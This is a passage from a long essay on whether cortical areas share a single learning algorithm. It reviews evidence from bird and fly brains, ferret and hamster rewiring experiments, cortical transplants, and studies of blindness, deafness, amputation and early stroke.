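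However, convergence also weakens an argument for uniformity. If similar wiring can evolve twice independently, then similar wiring in two cortical areas is weaker evidence that they run the same learning algorithm. Many different algorithms could also involve receiving a signal, combining it with others and sending out the result, because that sequence is so basic.

None of these studies measured how connections change with experience. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues came closest, with a mathematical model that grew randomly wired networks in the developmental order of either the chick or the mouse. Both orders produced similar spontaneous activity, but the networks didn't learn. A supporter of uniformity could also take separate origins as proof that the algorithm is robust, or common descent as proof that it is ancient. The bird evidence is therefore a weak test of whether there is one learning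 rule.

### Bigger brains and more neurons

Byrnes thinks evolution mostly enlarged an old design. In *Two subsystems* he compares the telencephalon's share of brain volume across species. The telencephalon, which consists mainly of the cortex or pallium and the striatum, makes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in certain parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. He infers that recognisably intelligent and flexible behaviour needs a massively scaled-up learning subsystem.

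The order is suggestive, but the percentages show the telencephalon's share of the brain, not its size. Parrots have nearly the same share as chimpanzees, although their brains weigh at most 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. Humans and chimpanzees differ much more in the amount of telencephalon than in its share. If a human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, these percentages imply that humans have about 3.7 times as much telencephalon as chimpanzees, but only about twice as much of the rest of the brain. The figures also measure the size of a learning system only if Byrnes is right that the telencephalon learns from scratch.

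Body size also complicates the comparison, since large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are especially clever. Elephants, for example, have bigger brains than people. Researchers often correct for this by using brain size relative to body size, but the choice of correction can affect the answer. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that inventive behaviour in birds is associated with larger brains, both in absolute terms and relative to body size, and with more neurons in the pallium.

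Neuron counts help explain how small brains can do so much. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. They also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron in parrots and 0.98 in songbirds, compared with 0.26 in mammals.

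Güntürkün says a 10-gram bird brain and a 400-gram chimpanzee brain do much the same things. The bird brain has twice the neuron density and a larger share of its neurons in the forebrain, but the chimpanzee brain has forty times the mass. If large and small primate brains pack neurons about equally tightly, the chimpanzee would still have several times as many pallial neurons. Either the number of neurons doesn't fully explain these abilities, or the tests miss things that chimpanzees do better.

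Birds may also need more neurons than mammals for the same computation. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that they do, because they lack pyramidal neurons and the long connections these cells make. If so, birds' abilities are even harder to explain by neuron count.

Brain regions have also expanded unevenly. Parrots have a much larger relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum than other birds do. But crows are clever without the enlarged relay, so it can't be a general requirement for intelligence.

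The comparison between humans and chimpanzees matters most for Byrnes's inference, because the two species are close relatives but differ greatly in ability. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and far more telencephalon than chimpanzees, which fits an explanation based on scale. But humans may also have something new. One proposal, discussed in the same review of tool use, is that people use tools so well because they have groups of neurons, absent in some monkeys, that respond to the sight of tool use. These groups could be innate, or they could form in any animal that has a large enough cortex and grows up around tools.

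Brain volume can't separate these possibilities, because a small innate circuit for language, for example, would hardly show up in a telencephalon that had almost quadrupled in size. The evidence supports Byrnes's claim that flexible intelligence goes with a large learning system, at least among vertebrates. It doesn't show that enlarging a chimpanzee's cortex would be enough to produce a human mind.

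### Two routes for smell in the fruit fly

Byrnes extends the idea of an old design to insects, whose last common ancestor with humans he puts at about 700 million years ago. In a fruit fly, smell signals go to both the mushroom body, which Byrnes believes shares an evolutionary origin with the cortex, and the lateral horn. He treats the mushroom body as a learning system and the lateral horn as an innate one, much like the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in mammals.

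The insect mushroom body is one of the clearest known examples of a learner with hardwired steering. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* describes how it works. Thousands of small neurons called Kenyon cells respond to smells, with only a few active for any one smell. They connect to a much smaller set of output neurons arranged in separate compartments. Each compartment has its own dopamine neuron, which controls how the connections there change. The dopamine neurons signal things that matter to a fly from the start, such as sugar and electric shock. When researchers destroyed the mushroom body with chemicals, flies could no longer learn to avoid a smell, but they still avoided smells that innately repel them.

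The wiring fits the same division. *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* reports that connections into the lateral horn are much the same from fly to fly. But flies can learn from arbitrary patterns of input to the mushroom body, so a pattern can become a useful cue without having an innate meaning. This supports learning from scratch in the fly. It is weaker evidence that the mushroom body and the cortex share an origin, because the bird studies show how much resemblance can mislead even among vertebrates.

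The two routes are connected. Dolan and colleagues (2019), in *Neurogenetic dissection of the Drosophila lateral horn reveals major outputs*, found that about 30 percent of the lateral horn's projections converge with outputs from the mushroom body. *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers* identifies two types of lateral horn neuron that flies need both to recall that a smell is bad and to approach some smells they have never learned about. Training changes how these neurons respond. This is consistent with Byrnes's account, which allows innate circuits to receive learned signals, but it means that checking whether a fly's response passes through the lateral horn isn't enough to tell whether the response is learned.

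## Rewiring experiments in newborn animals

In the 1980s, researchers began testing whether one cortical area can learn to process another's input. They rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn hamsters and ferrets into parts of the brain that normally handle touch or sound. These experiments are some of the most direct tests of a shared learning rule.

### The ferret surgery

Ferrets suit the experiment because they have a highly organised visual system but are very immature at birth. The axons that will link the thalamus to the cortex haven't yet grown into the cortex proper, so researchers can change what A1 receives before its normal input arrives.

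In a normal ferret, the retina sends fibres mainly to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual relay in the thalamus, and to the superior colliculus. The auditory relay, the medial geniculate nucleus, gets its signals from the inferior colliculus, which lies next to the superior colliculus. Mao and Pallas (2013), in *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, describe how they rewire the left side of the brain within 24 hours of birth:

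1. They burn away the surface layer of the left superior colliculus, which removes one of the retina's main targets.
2. They burn away the core of the inferior colliculus on both sides, which removes the main source of sound signals.
3. They cut the bundle of fibres that leads from the left inferior colliculus to the thalamus.

Retinal fibres then grow into the vacant medial geniculate nucleus, where they form scattered clusters, as Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997) found in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*. The surgeons leave the fibres from this nucleus to A1 intact, so visual signals reach A1 through fibres that would have carried auditory signals. The researchers return the young ferrets to their mothers and examine them as adults.

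*Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* (O'Leary, 1989) describes an early version of the experiment in which the surgeons also removed part of the visual cortex. This made the lateral geniculate nucleus wither, leaving the retinal fibres with even fewer targets to connect to.

### Visual responses in the auditory cortex

Many cells in V1 respond best to edges at a particular angle. This property, called orientation selectivity, arises mostly in the cortex. A V1 cell combines signals from thalamic cells whose positions line up along an axis, and local connections amplify the result. If A1 also develops orientation selectivity, it must be doing some of V1's processing and not just passing signals along.

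Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, found that cells in rewired A1 were about as selective for orientation and direction of movement as cells in normal V1. Rewired A1 also had similar proportions of simple cells, which respond to an edge in one exact position, and complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region. But compared with V1 cells, the cells in rewired A1 responded more weakly to visual stimuli, each covered a larger part of the scene, and they reacted more slowly to electrical stimulation of their inputs.

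In rewired ferrets, A1 also develops a two-dimensional map of visual space, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene. A1 normally has a map of pitch, which varies along one dimension. The incoming fibres spread widely and overlap, so they don't provide the map's order. Sur (2015), in *Cortical Development*, infers that the cortex creates this order by strengthening connections from inputs that tend to be active together. Neighbouring points on the retina are often active at the same time, so this rule would produce a map. It is a good candidate for a learning rule that V1 and A1 share, but the researchers inferred it from the finished map and didn't observe the connections changing.

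Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then looked for a map of orientation in rewired A1. In V1, cells that prefer the same angle form patches. Patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres, around which the preferred angle rotates. Sharma and colleagues showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, and imaged the slight changes in reflected light that accompany cortical activity. Rewired A1 had pinwheels, but they were fewer and less regularly arranged than in V1. A1 in two normal ferrets showed no response to visual patterns.

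They also recorded from single cells, 42 in rewired A1 and 48 in normal V1, and found no statistical difference in how sharply the cells were tuned. The same was true of 31 cells in the anterior auditory field, an area next to A1 that also received visual signals.

Finally, they traced the horizontal connections that link distant cells within the upper layers of each area. In V1, these connections join patches that respond most strongly to similar angles. The table gives the main comparisons.

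| Measure | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning of single cells | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response in imaging |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual response in imaging |
| Patches of connected cells around one tracer injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of the connections | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |
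| Regularity of the connections | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

Visual input thus made A1's wiring more like V1's, but not the same. This is roughly what we would expect if the two areas use the same learning rule but begin with different wiring. However, the poorer map could also result from poorer input, and the experiment can't separate the effects of A1's own wiring from those of the signals it received. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the retinal signals that reach rewired A1 come from neurons called W cells, while V1 receives signals from X and Y cells. Mao and Pallas describe the visual input to rewired A1 as sparse.

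The rewired ferrets are weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. Newborn monkeys already have orientation-selective cells in V1, and cats and ferrets have some by the time their eyes open. Cats develop matching orientation maps for the two eyes even if the eyes never see anything at the same time. V1 may therefore start with some innate structure, which spontaneous activity refines before the animal sees anything. A1 presumably didn't evolve to detect visual edges, so the rewired ferrets show that patterned input can produce orientation selectivity without an innate plan for it, though V1 could still normally rely on one.

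Rewired auditory cortex also keeps much of its original function. Mao and Pallas recorded from 79 neurons in the auditory cortex of five rewired ferrets, classing 55 as auditory and 24 as multisensory. When they blocked inhibition with a drug, visual responses appeared in some neurons that had seemed purely auditory. One piece of cortex can apparently process two senses at once, though hearing suffers. In earlier work, Mao and Pallas had found that neurons in rewired auditory cortex respond to a broader range of pitches than normal, and that the cortex's pitch map is less orderly.

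### Whether the animals see with their auditory cortex

In 2000 Sur's group tested whether the rest of a ferret's brain treats the activity of orientation-selective cells in rewired A1 as light or as sound. They rewired one hemisphere and left the other normal. They then trained the ferrets to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound, according to Bioprocess Online (2000). When they showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, the ferrets went to the side for light. They should have gone to the side for sound if they had perceived the activity in A1 as sound.

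The researchers used lesions to check which pathway the animals were using. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces one ferret's scores. Destroying the normal visual thalamus on the rewired side did not significantly change its performance. Destroying the rewired A1 made it much worse at detecting lights on the affected side, but not at detecting sounds, probably because the auditory cortex on the other side was intact. The ferret therefore needed the rewired A1 to respond to lights on the affected side, which recordings alone could not have shown.

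Using the rewired pathway, the animals could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though they could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal pathway allows. This is harder than detecting a light, because the animal has to use some of the spatial detail in the image.

The behaviour doesn't show that A1 alone determines whether input is perceived as visual. Sur suggests that the whole auditory pathway beyond the thalamus in the rewired hemisphere may become visual, including the areas that receive A1's output. A1's new role would then depend on those areas learning to interpret its signals.

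Work on rewired mice shows that a signal's route also affects learning outside the cortex. The auditory thalamus sends signals directly to the amygdala, a structure beneath the cortex that is central to learned fear. *Patterning and Plasticity of the Cerebral Cortex* (Sur and Rubenstein, 2005) describes mice in which this pathway carried visual signals. The mice learned to fear a light about as quickly as normal mice learn to fear a sound, and much faster than normal mice learn to fear a light. This suggests that innate wiring can make some associations easier to learn than others, even when the signals it carries are unfamiliar.

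### Hamsters and touch cortex

The first rewiring experiments used hamsters, which are also very immature at birth. Desgent and Ptito (2012), in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, describe two versions. In one, surgeons removed the surface of the superior colliculus and cut the input to the auditory thalamus, much as in ferrets. In the other, they cut the fibres that carry touch signals to the thalamus, and retinal fibres grew into the thalamic touch nucleus. Cells in the somatosensory cortex then responded to visual orientation, movement and direction.

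The behavioural results from hamsters are in some ways stronger than those from ferrets. Rewired hamsters with no visual cortex learned visual discrimination tasks as well as normal hamsters did. When researchers destroyed the rewired hamsters' auditory cortex, the animals lost this ability and performed like ordinary hamsters without a visual cortex. The auditory cortex had therefore taken over enough of V1's function for normal performance on these tasks. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a loss of visual detail like the one found in ferrets.

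These experiments extend the result to a second species and a third sense. They also give a hint about how cortex works in normal animals. Some cells in the hamsters' somatosensory cortex responded to both touch and vision, and their response to each was normal for that sense. O'Leary took this as support for the simplest explanation, that primary sensory areas normally process their inputs in fundamentally similar ways.

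### Transplanting one area into another

Researchers have also tested whether areas are interchangeable by moving the tissue and leaving the inputs where they are. When they transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the somatosensory cortex of other rats, the grafts received fibres from the touch part of the thalamus and formed barrels, the clusters of cells in a rodent's somatosensory cortex that each correspond to one whisker. Visual cortex doesn't normally have barrels, so the tissue had developed a structure characteristic of its new location.

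This flexibility disappears early. Sur reports that the grafts had to come from embryos younger than 16 days to form substantial connections with the touch thalamus. Older grafts were already committed to connecting with the visual thalamus. Outputs became fixed even earlier. Tissue moved from the back of the cortex to the front on day 12 could send axons to the spinal cord, as frontal cortex does. Tissue moved on day 14 sent them to the superior colliculus instead, as visual cortex does.

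A rat's pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so a piece of cortex becomes predisposed to certain connections well before it receives signals from the outside world. Rewiring can work after this point because the surgeons change the input to the auditory thalamus, and A1 still gets its input from the thalamic nucleus it is predisposed to connect with. If A1 had to attract fibres from the visual thalamus, the experiment might well fail. The ferret experiments therefore show flexibility in the signals A1 can process, but not in where those signals come from.

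The transplant experiments also provide less evidence about learning than the ferret experiments do. Barrels and long axons are anatomical features, and the transplant experiments didn't test whether a graft of visual cortex could help a rat recognise something by touch.

### Moving areas with genes and signalling molecules

In 1989, O'Leary used the transplants and the rewired animals to argue that the embryo first builds a fairly uniform "protocortex", and that later influences, including signals from the thalamus, split it into areas. The opposing "protomap" hypothesis held that the dividing cells that produce the cortex already contain the plan of its areas.

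Genetic experiments have since shown that much of the plan for cortical areas doesn't come from the thalamus. Cells at the front edge of the embryonic forebrain release a protein called FGF8. When researchers made mouse embryos produce it in an abnormal place, the mice developed a second somatosensory area. The activity of another gene, Emx2, varies in a gradient across the early cortex. In mice without Emx2, cortex that would normally become visual has the molecular features of somatosensory cortex, and the fibres from the thalamus shift to match. Smaller changes in the gene's activity enlarge some areas and shrink others. Several genes that distinguish cortical areas also become active in the right places even if fibres from the thalamus never arrive.

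These experiments refute the strongest form of the protocortex idea, in which the thalamus imposes areas on an initially uniform cortex. But input still affects how areas develop. For example, *Prenatal thalamic waves regulate cortical area size prior to sensory processing* reports that removing the eyes of mouse embryos enlarges the whisker region of the somatosensory cortex. By 2005, Sur and Rubenstein, whose research covered the two sides of the question, considered the controversy over and thought that genes and input interact to form areas.

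The genetic results are less of a problem for a shared learning rule. The molecules that mark out an area also help guide fibres from the thalamus to it, so much of what FGF8 and Emx2 control may be the map of inputs that even a uniform learner needs. To count against a shared rule, the experiments would have to show that the genes also change how an area learns from its input. Researchers could test this, for instance, by sending the same signals to a normal somatosensory area and to cortex that altered genes had made somatosensory, then comparing how the connections change. The existing studies compared gene activity, area size and wiring.

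### Whether A1 took on a new function

Makin and Krakauer argue that neuroscientists have exaggerated how far the cortex can change its function, and they treat the rewired ferrets as the most striking case against their view. They use three criteria for true reorganisation:

1. The area receives a new input, or in motor cortex produces a new output.
2. The area performs a new computation that it doesn't perform in a normal animal.
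3. The new input and computation matter for what the animal does.

The ferrets meet the first criterion, but only because surgeons changed the input. Makin and Krakauer object that this would never happen naturally. *Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice* (Hunt and colleagues, 2005) describes misdirected retinal fibres in mice deaf from birth, so something similar may happen without surgery. Another complication is that normal auditory cortex isn't purely auditory. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20 percent of neurons in ferrets' primary auditory areas are sensitive to visual stimuli. Sharma and colleagues saw no visual response when they imaged normal A1, so these influences are probably too weak or scattered to form a map. The surgery may still have strengthened visual input that A1 already had.

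The second and third criteria are harder to meet together. Rewired A1 has an orientation map, which looks like a new computation, but the ferrets in the behavioural test only had to detect a light and could have done that without the map. Makin and Krakauer conclude that A1 was applying a generic operation, signal detection, to an unfamiliar input. On their account, A1 could do this because it already shares a basic design with V1. In both areas, input from the thalamus arrives in layer 4, excitatory connections amplify it, and inhibition between neighbouring cells sharpens it.

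Their argument is persuasive about the light test, but it doesn't fully explain the other results. Distinguishing coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detecting a signal, and so do the hamsters' discrimination tasks. The horizontal connections also count against the idea that rewired A1 was an ordinary A1 with unusual input. One tracer injection labelled three times as many patches in rewired A1 as in normal A1, and the connections spread in a different direction. The visual signals had shaped some of the circuit that processed them. Whether this amounts to a new computation depends on how broadly one defines A1's usual computation.

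This disagreement matters less for the uniformity debate than it first appears. Makin and Krakauer support their view by quoting Sur's group, which had also suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". If they are right, the ferret experiments don't support the idea that cortex can take on any function. But a generic operation that works on both sound and light is close to what Mountcastle proposed. The critics of reorganisation are therefore defending a limited form of uniformity, in which sensory areas share a computation.

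Two areas could perform the same computation without sharing a learning rule, if genes built the same circuit in both and experience made only small adjustments. The changes in A1's wiring suggest that experience did more than that. O'Leary had already considered that mature sensory areas might differ and that visual input might have altered A1 as it developed. He pointed out that the areas would then at least have to start out similar, or be able to develop in more than one way.

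The evidence is also narrow. Sharma and colleagues used only six rewired ferrets and operated around the time of birth, so we can infer little from the results about what adult cortex can learn. More importantly, the rewired areas were all sensory. Auditory, visual and somatosensory cortex have similar layers and receive similar kinds of input from the thalamus, so they are the areas most likely to be able to replace one another. The uniformity hypothesis also covers the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and lacks some features that primary sensory areas share. Makin and Krakauer consider it an open question whether visual input would have had the same effect there.

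If prefrontal cortex developed orientation-selective cells and a map of visual space, that would be much stronger evidence for a common learning rule than the ferret experiments provide. A failure would be harder to interpret, because prefrontal cortex normally receives signals that other areas have already processed. Its settings might be poorly suited to raw signals from the eye even if it used the same learning rule as V1.

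## Blindness, deafness, amputation and early brain injury

The rewired ferrets showed that auditory cortex can process signals from the eyes, but hearing and vision make similar demands on the cortex. It is harder to tell whether an area can take on very different work, such as language. Most of the evidence comes from people, and because researchers can't reroute a newborn child's nerves, they study the effects of blindness, deafness, amputation and early strokes. The first three change the input the cortex receives, while a stroke can destroy part of the cortex itself.

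| Condition | What changes | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness from birth | Visual cortex never receives normal signals from the eyes | Whether an area takes on other work when its usual input is missing | Most studies compare blind and sighted adults, which doesn't show how either group's cortex started out |
| Deafness from birth | Auditory cortex receives no sound until someone fits an implant | Whether an area can still do its original work after years without input | The most detailed results come from a few cats |
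| Amputation in adulthood | Touch signals from the limb stop | Whether a mature map changes | It shows little about how the map first formed |
| Brain injury around birth | Cortex that normally does a job is missing | Whether other cortex can learn that job | Injuries vary, and many also destroy connections |

### Braille and speech in the visual cortex

In 1996 Sadato and colleagues scanned blind people as they read Braille and found that V1 became active. A scan can't show whether such activity helps the reader, so in 1997 Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Blind readers made twice as many errors as they did when the researchers fired the pulses into the air.

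In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer give two reasons for caution. Repeated pulses affect regions beyond the one under the coil. The pulses also disrupted reading more over the visual cortex than over the cortex that handles movement and touch for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex only assisted with touch. Researchers later found that pulses over V1 also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from impaired language processing.

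The visual cortex of people born blind responds to spoken language. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review studies in which this cortex responded more strongly to meaningful words and to sentences with more complex grammar. People with stronger responses also did better on grammatical tasks. Other parts of the visual cortex respond to mental arithmetic, and the response depends on how hard the problem is.

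Based on such results, the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny proposed in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on a wide range of unrelated functions. If she is right, blindness provides better evidence for a shared learning rule than the ferret experiments do. Grammar has little in common with detecting edges, so an area that could learn either would probably need a fairly general way of learning.

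Pluripotency is still a different claim from uniformity, because it concerns the range of jobs an area can take on. Two areas could share a learning rule even if their connections confined them to different jobs, so evidence against pluripotency is not necessarily evidence against a shared algorithm.

The Braille results also can't show that the cortex learns from scratch. The 1996 scans show what the cortex does after years of blindness, and V1 could have started with innate visual circuits that later adapted to another use. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* nonetheless cites the scans to support the view that the neocortex is essentially a blank slate at birth.

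### Face and body regions in people who have never seen

Much of the visual cortex in blind people keeps the layout it has in sighted people. In sighted people, the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more to faces than to other objects. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) taught people blind from an early age to recognise simple drawings of faces that a device had converted into sound. The left fusiform face area responded more to these faces than to other shapes. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) found a similar preference in adults born blind, and the response also varied with the orientation of the face.

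The same is true of other regions. A region that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel a model of a hand. The motion area MT responds to moving sounds and touches. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* found that, across many kinds of object, the pattern of activity that sounds produced in blind people resembled the one that pictures produced in sighted people.

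These regions could arise from a shared learning rule and innate connections, so they are not necessarily innate modules. If genes have connected a region to the parts of the brain that deal with people, a general learner would probably represent faces there, whichever sense supplied them. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* similarly argues that general-purpose architecture and experience produce the regions, and notes that newborn macaques don't have face regions.

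Blindness studies can't easily decide between these explanations. According to Xiao and colleagues, researchers who emphasise the preserved layout think two things guide it: local circuits suited to a particular feature, such as shape or motion, and existing long-range connections. Only specialised local circuits would be a problem for uniformity. Blindness leaves both the circuits and the connections in place, so the layout would look the same whichever guided it.

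### Latent inputs or new functions

Makin and Krakauer think that blindness amplifies inputs the visual cortex already has. On this account, weak signals from hearing, touch and other brain regions reach the visual cortex in everyone, but visual signals normally mask them. Without vision, the weaker signals have more effect, practice strengthens them further, and the area applies much the same computation as before.

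They have good evidence that such inputs exist. Researchers can use activity in sighted people's visual cortex to identify what kind of object those people are hearing, though less accurately than when they see it. Sighted people who learn Braille also activate the visual region that normally responds to written words. In mice, Zeiger and colleagues destroyed the patch of touch cortex that responds to one whisker. Neighbouring patches did not recruit new cells to respond to that whisker. Cells that already responded to it became more responsive, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it.

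Language is the hardest case for this explanation, which might account for only some of the responses. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* suggests that when a person hears a word, the brain may send the visual areas information about how the thing it names looks or moves. This could help sighted people predict what they are about to see, and it might have a larger effect in blind people, who have no competing visual signals. The idea is plausible for a verb such as "run", but it is less clear how it would explain the visual cortex's responses to complicated grammar or hard arithmetic.

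Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) continue to defend pluripotency in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. Xiao and colleagues, who include Tian, reply to Makin and Krakauer. They accept that the strict definition of reorganisation is reasonable and that nobody has conclusively shown an entirely new computation. But they argue that stronger existing inputs alone can't explain why a region responds to one kind of thinking and not another, or why its response depends on the task's difficulty.

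The age at which people lose their sight also matters. The visual cortex of people born blind has stronger or more differentiated responses to speech and mathematics than that of people who became blind as adults. If blindness only uncovered existing inputs, the results might be more similar across ages, although Makin and Krakauer allow that these inputs are more readily strengthened early in life. Age doesn't always make much difference, since sounds of different categories produce broadly similar changes in people who lost their sight early and late.

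In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two accounts by including newborns. They scanned 30 adults born blind, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants at rest, and measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. Half of the infants were scanned within about 11 days of birth.

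In sighted adults, the visual areas beyond V1 were more closely linked to the auditory, touch and motor areas than to the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, they were more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex, and the infants resembled the blind adults. The infants' overall pattern of links correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and 0.52 with that of sighted adults. Their V1 fell between the two adult groups, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.59, which did not differ reliably.

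This supports part of the latent-input account. Newborns already have a link between the visual and prefrontal cortex, so blindness doesn't need to create one. But it also means sighted adults are a poor guide to how the cortex starts out, since seeing has changed their brains too.

Some features did seem to develop because of blindness. Blind adults had much stronger links within each hemisphere than between hemispheres, whereas infants resembled sighted adults in this respect. In blind adults, the visual region that responds to language was also linked most strongly to the prefrontal region that responds to language, and the regions for mathematics were paired in the same way. Infants lacked this clear pairing, though the visual region that responds to mathematics in blind adults was already linked slightly more strongly to the prefrontal region for mathematics than to the one for language.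 Tian and colleagues caution that adult maps may not fit infant brains well.

The inputs therefore probably exist from birth, while much of the division of labour develops later. We would expect this if a general learner received signals from the prefrontal cortex and little from the eyes. The evidence is indirect, though, because linked activity at rest doesn't show what a region computes. A better test would follow blind children over several years and check whether their visual cortex starts to respond to grammar as those links become more specialised.

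Bock and Fine (2014), in *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals*, suggest a framework that could accommodate both sides. They compare the cortex to a "mixture of experts", a machine-learning system in which several learners specialise in different tasks and the system sends each task to the learner that handles it best. The learners can all use the same learning rule, with small initial differences steering them towards different tasks. A cortical area could then be strongly biased towards certain tasks and still take on others if it never received its usual ones.

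### Deaf cats and restored senses

In deaf cats, researchers can test what a deprived area contributes by cooling a small piece of cortex to switch it off temporarily. In 2010 Lomber and colleagues compared three cats born deaf with three hearing cats on a range of visual tasks. The deaf cats did better only at locating things far out to the side and detecting motion. Cooling an auditory region that normally helps locate sounds removed the first advantage, and cooling another auditory region removed the second. In both cases, the deaf cats still performed about as well as hearing cats.

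The deprived auditory cortex therefore helped the animals see, but in tasks close to its usual work. It could not replace the visual cortex. In a related 2011 study, Meredith and colleagues cooled a visual area that cats need for visual detection, and both deaf and hearing cats failed the visual task.

Cooling A1 had no significant effect on the deaf cats' vision, whereas the rewired ferrets needed A1 in order to respond to lights. Makin and Krakauer take the cat result as evidence that low-level sensory cortex is not pluripotent. But the ferrets' surgery had sent signals from the eyes to A1 through its normal input route, which deafness alone does not do. A1 may be able to learn from visual signals and still take no part in vision because so few of them reach it. The cat result shows that A1's role is hard to change, but not whether A1 and V1 share a learning rule.

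Restoring a missing sense also tests whether an area has changed its function. Land and colleagues recorded from one of the auditory regions that help deaf cats see, in adult cats fitted with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. The region responded to the implant no differently in cats born deaf than in cats that had been able to hear. Some cells in the deaf cats still responded to visual stimuli, but far more responded to the implant. Deaf children also benefit from implants, most of all if they receive them before their first birthday, though implants can restore a reasonable amount of hearing even after age seven.

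Vision gives a similar result. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could see something immediately, and they experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look different in length. If other functions had completely taken over their visual cortex, surgery should have given them much less sight.

The cataract result is one of the few here that bear on learning from scratch, since it suggests that part of the visual system works without ordinary visual experience. But some light may have passed through the cataracts and given the cortex something to learn from. Makin and Krakauer respond by citing a study of fish whose visual circuits formed without any neural activity during development. Fish don't have a neocortex, so that study can't settle whether the children's cortex learned from this light.

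### Scans before and after an amputation

When adult monkeys lose sensation from an arm, much of the change that appears in the touch cortex happens below it. After researchers cut the nerves from an arm, cells in the hand region of the touch cortex began to respond to the face, which seemed to show that adult cortex changes its function easily. But when later researchers silenced the brainstem relay that normally carries signals from the hand, the response to the face disappeared.

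Brain maps can also show a takeover that didn't happen, because researchers often assign each point to whichever body part activates it most. In one study, they numbed a finger and left it out of the analysis, and the neighbouring fingers seemed to have invaded its territory. They got the same map when they left that finger out of their analysis of scans taken before the anaesthetic.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, compared the same people before and after they lost an arm. The team, which includes Makin, scanned three adults twice before amputation and repeatedly afterwards, following one for six months, another for a year and a half and the third for five years. Sixteen people with both arms served as controls. Participants moved individual fingers during the scans. After the operation, the amputees tried to move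 the fingers of the missing hand, which they could still feel.

Six months after the amputation, each finger's activity pattern correlated with its pattern from before the amputation at between 0.68 and 0.91. The researchers also trained a program to distinguish the fingers using scans from either before or after the amputation, then tested it on scans from the other period. At the final scans, its accuracy was about 90 percent for two people and 67 percent for the third, all better than chance. The third person had poor control of the hand before losing it. The lip region, which is next to the hand region on the brain's map, did not spread into it. It also did not seem to have spread in 26 other people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

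Three people are a small sample, and the distinction between fingers may have weakened slightly in two of them. But the scans are strong evidence against a large takeover in adults. They also fit an earlier study from Makin's group, *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016), which found maps of individual fingers decades after amputation.

The result provides very little evidence about whether cortical areas share a learning algorithm. Any learner that changes slowly in adulthood may keep what it has learned, and the hand region probably still receives commands from the parts of the brain that plan movement. Schone and colleagues mention that other researchers have found changes in the map in children, so the map may be less stable earlier in life.

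### Language after early brain injury

When a stroke destroys the usual language areas in an adult, the right hemisphere rarely makes up for the loss. About 30 percent of stroke patients develop aphasia, a loss of language ability, and fewer than 24 percent of those recover fully within 18 months, according to *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*. Children who have a stroke around the time of birth do much better. They often score below their peers well into middle childhood, but epilepsy accounts for much of the difference, and those without it often have only subtle language problems, if any.

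After a large left-sided stroke in infancy, language usually moves to the right hemisphere. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* reports that people who had such strokes did well on all the study's tests of grammar and comprehension. They processed sentences in right-hemisphere areas that exactly mirror the usual ones on the left. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* found that, among four-year-olds with such strokes, those whose connections favoured the right hemisphere more strongly had better language.

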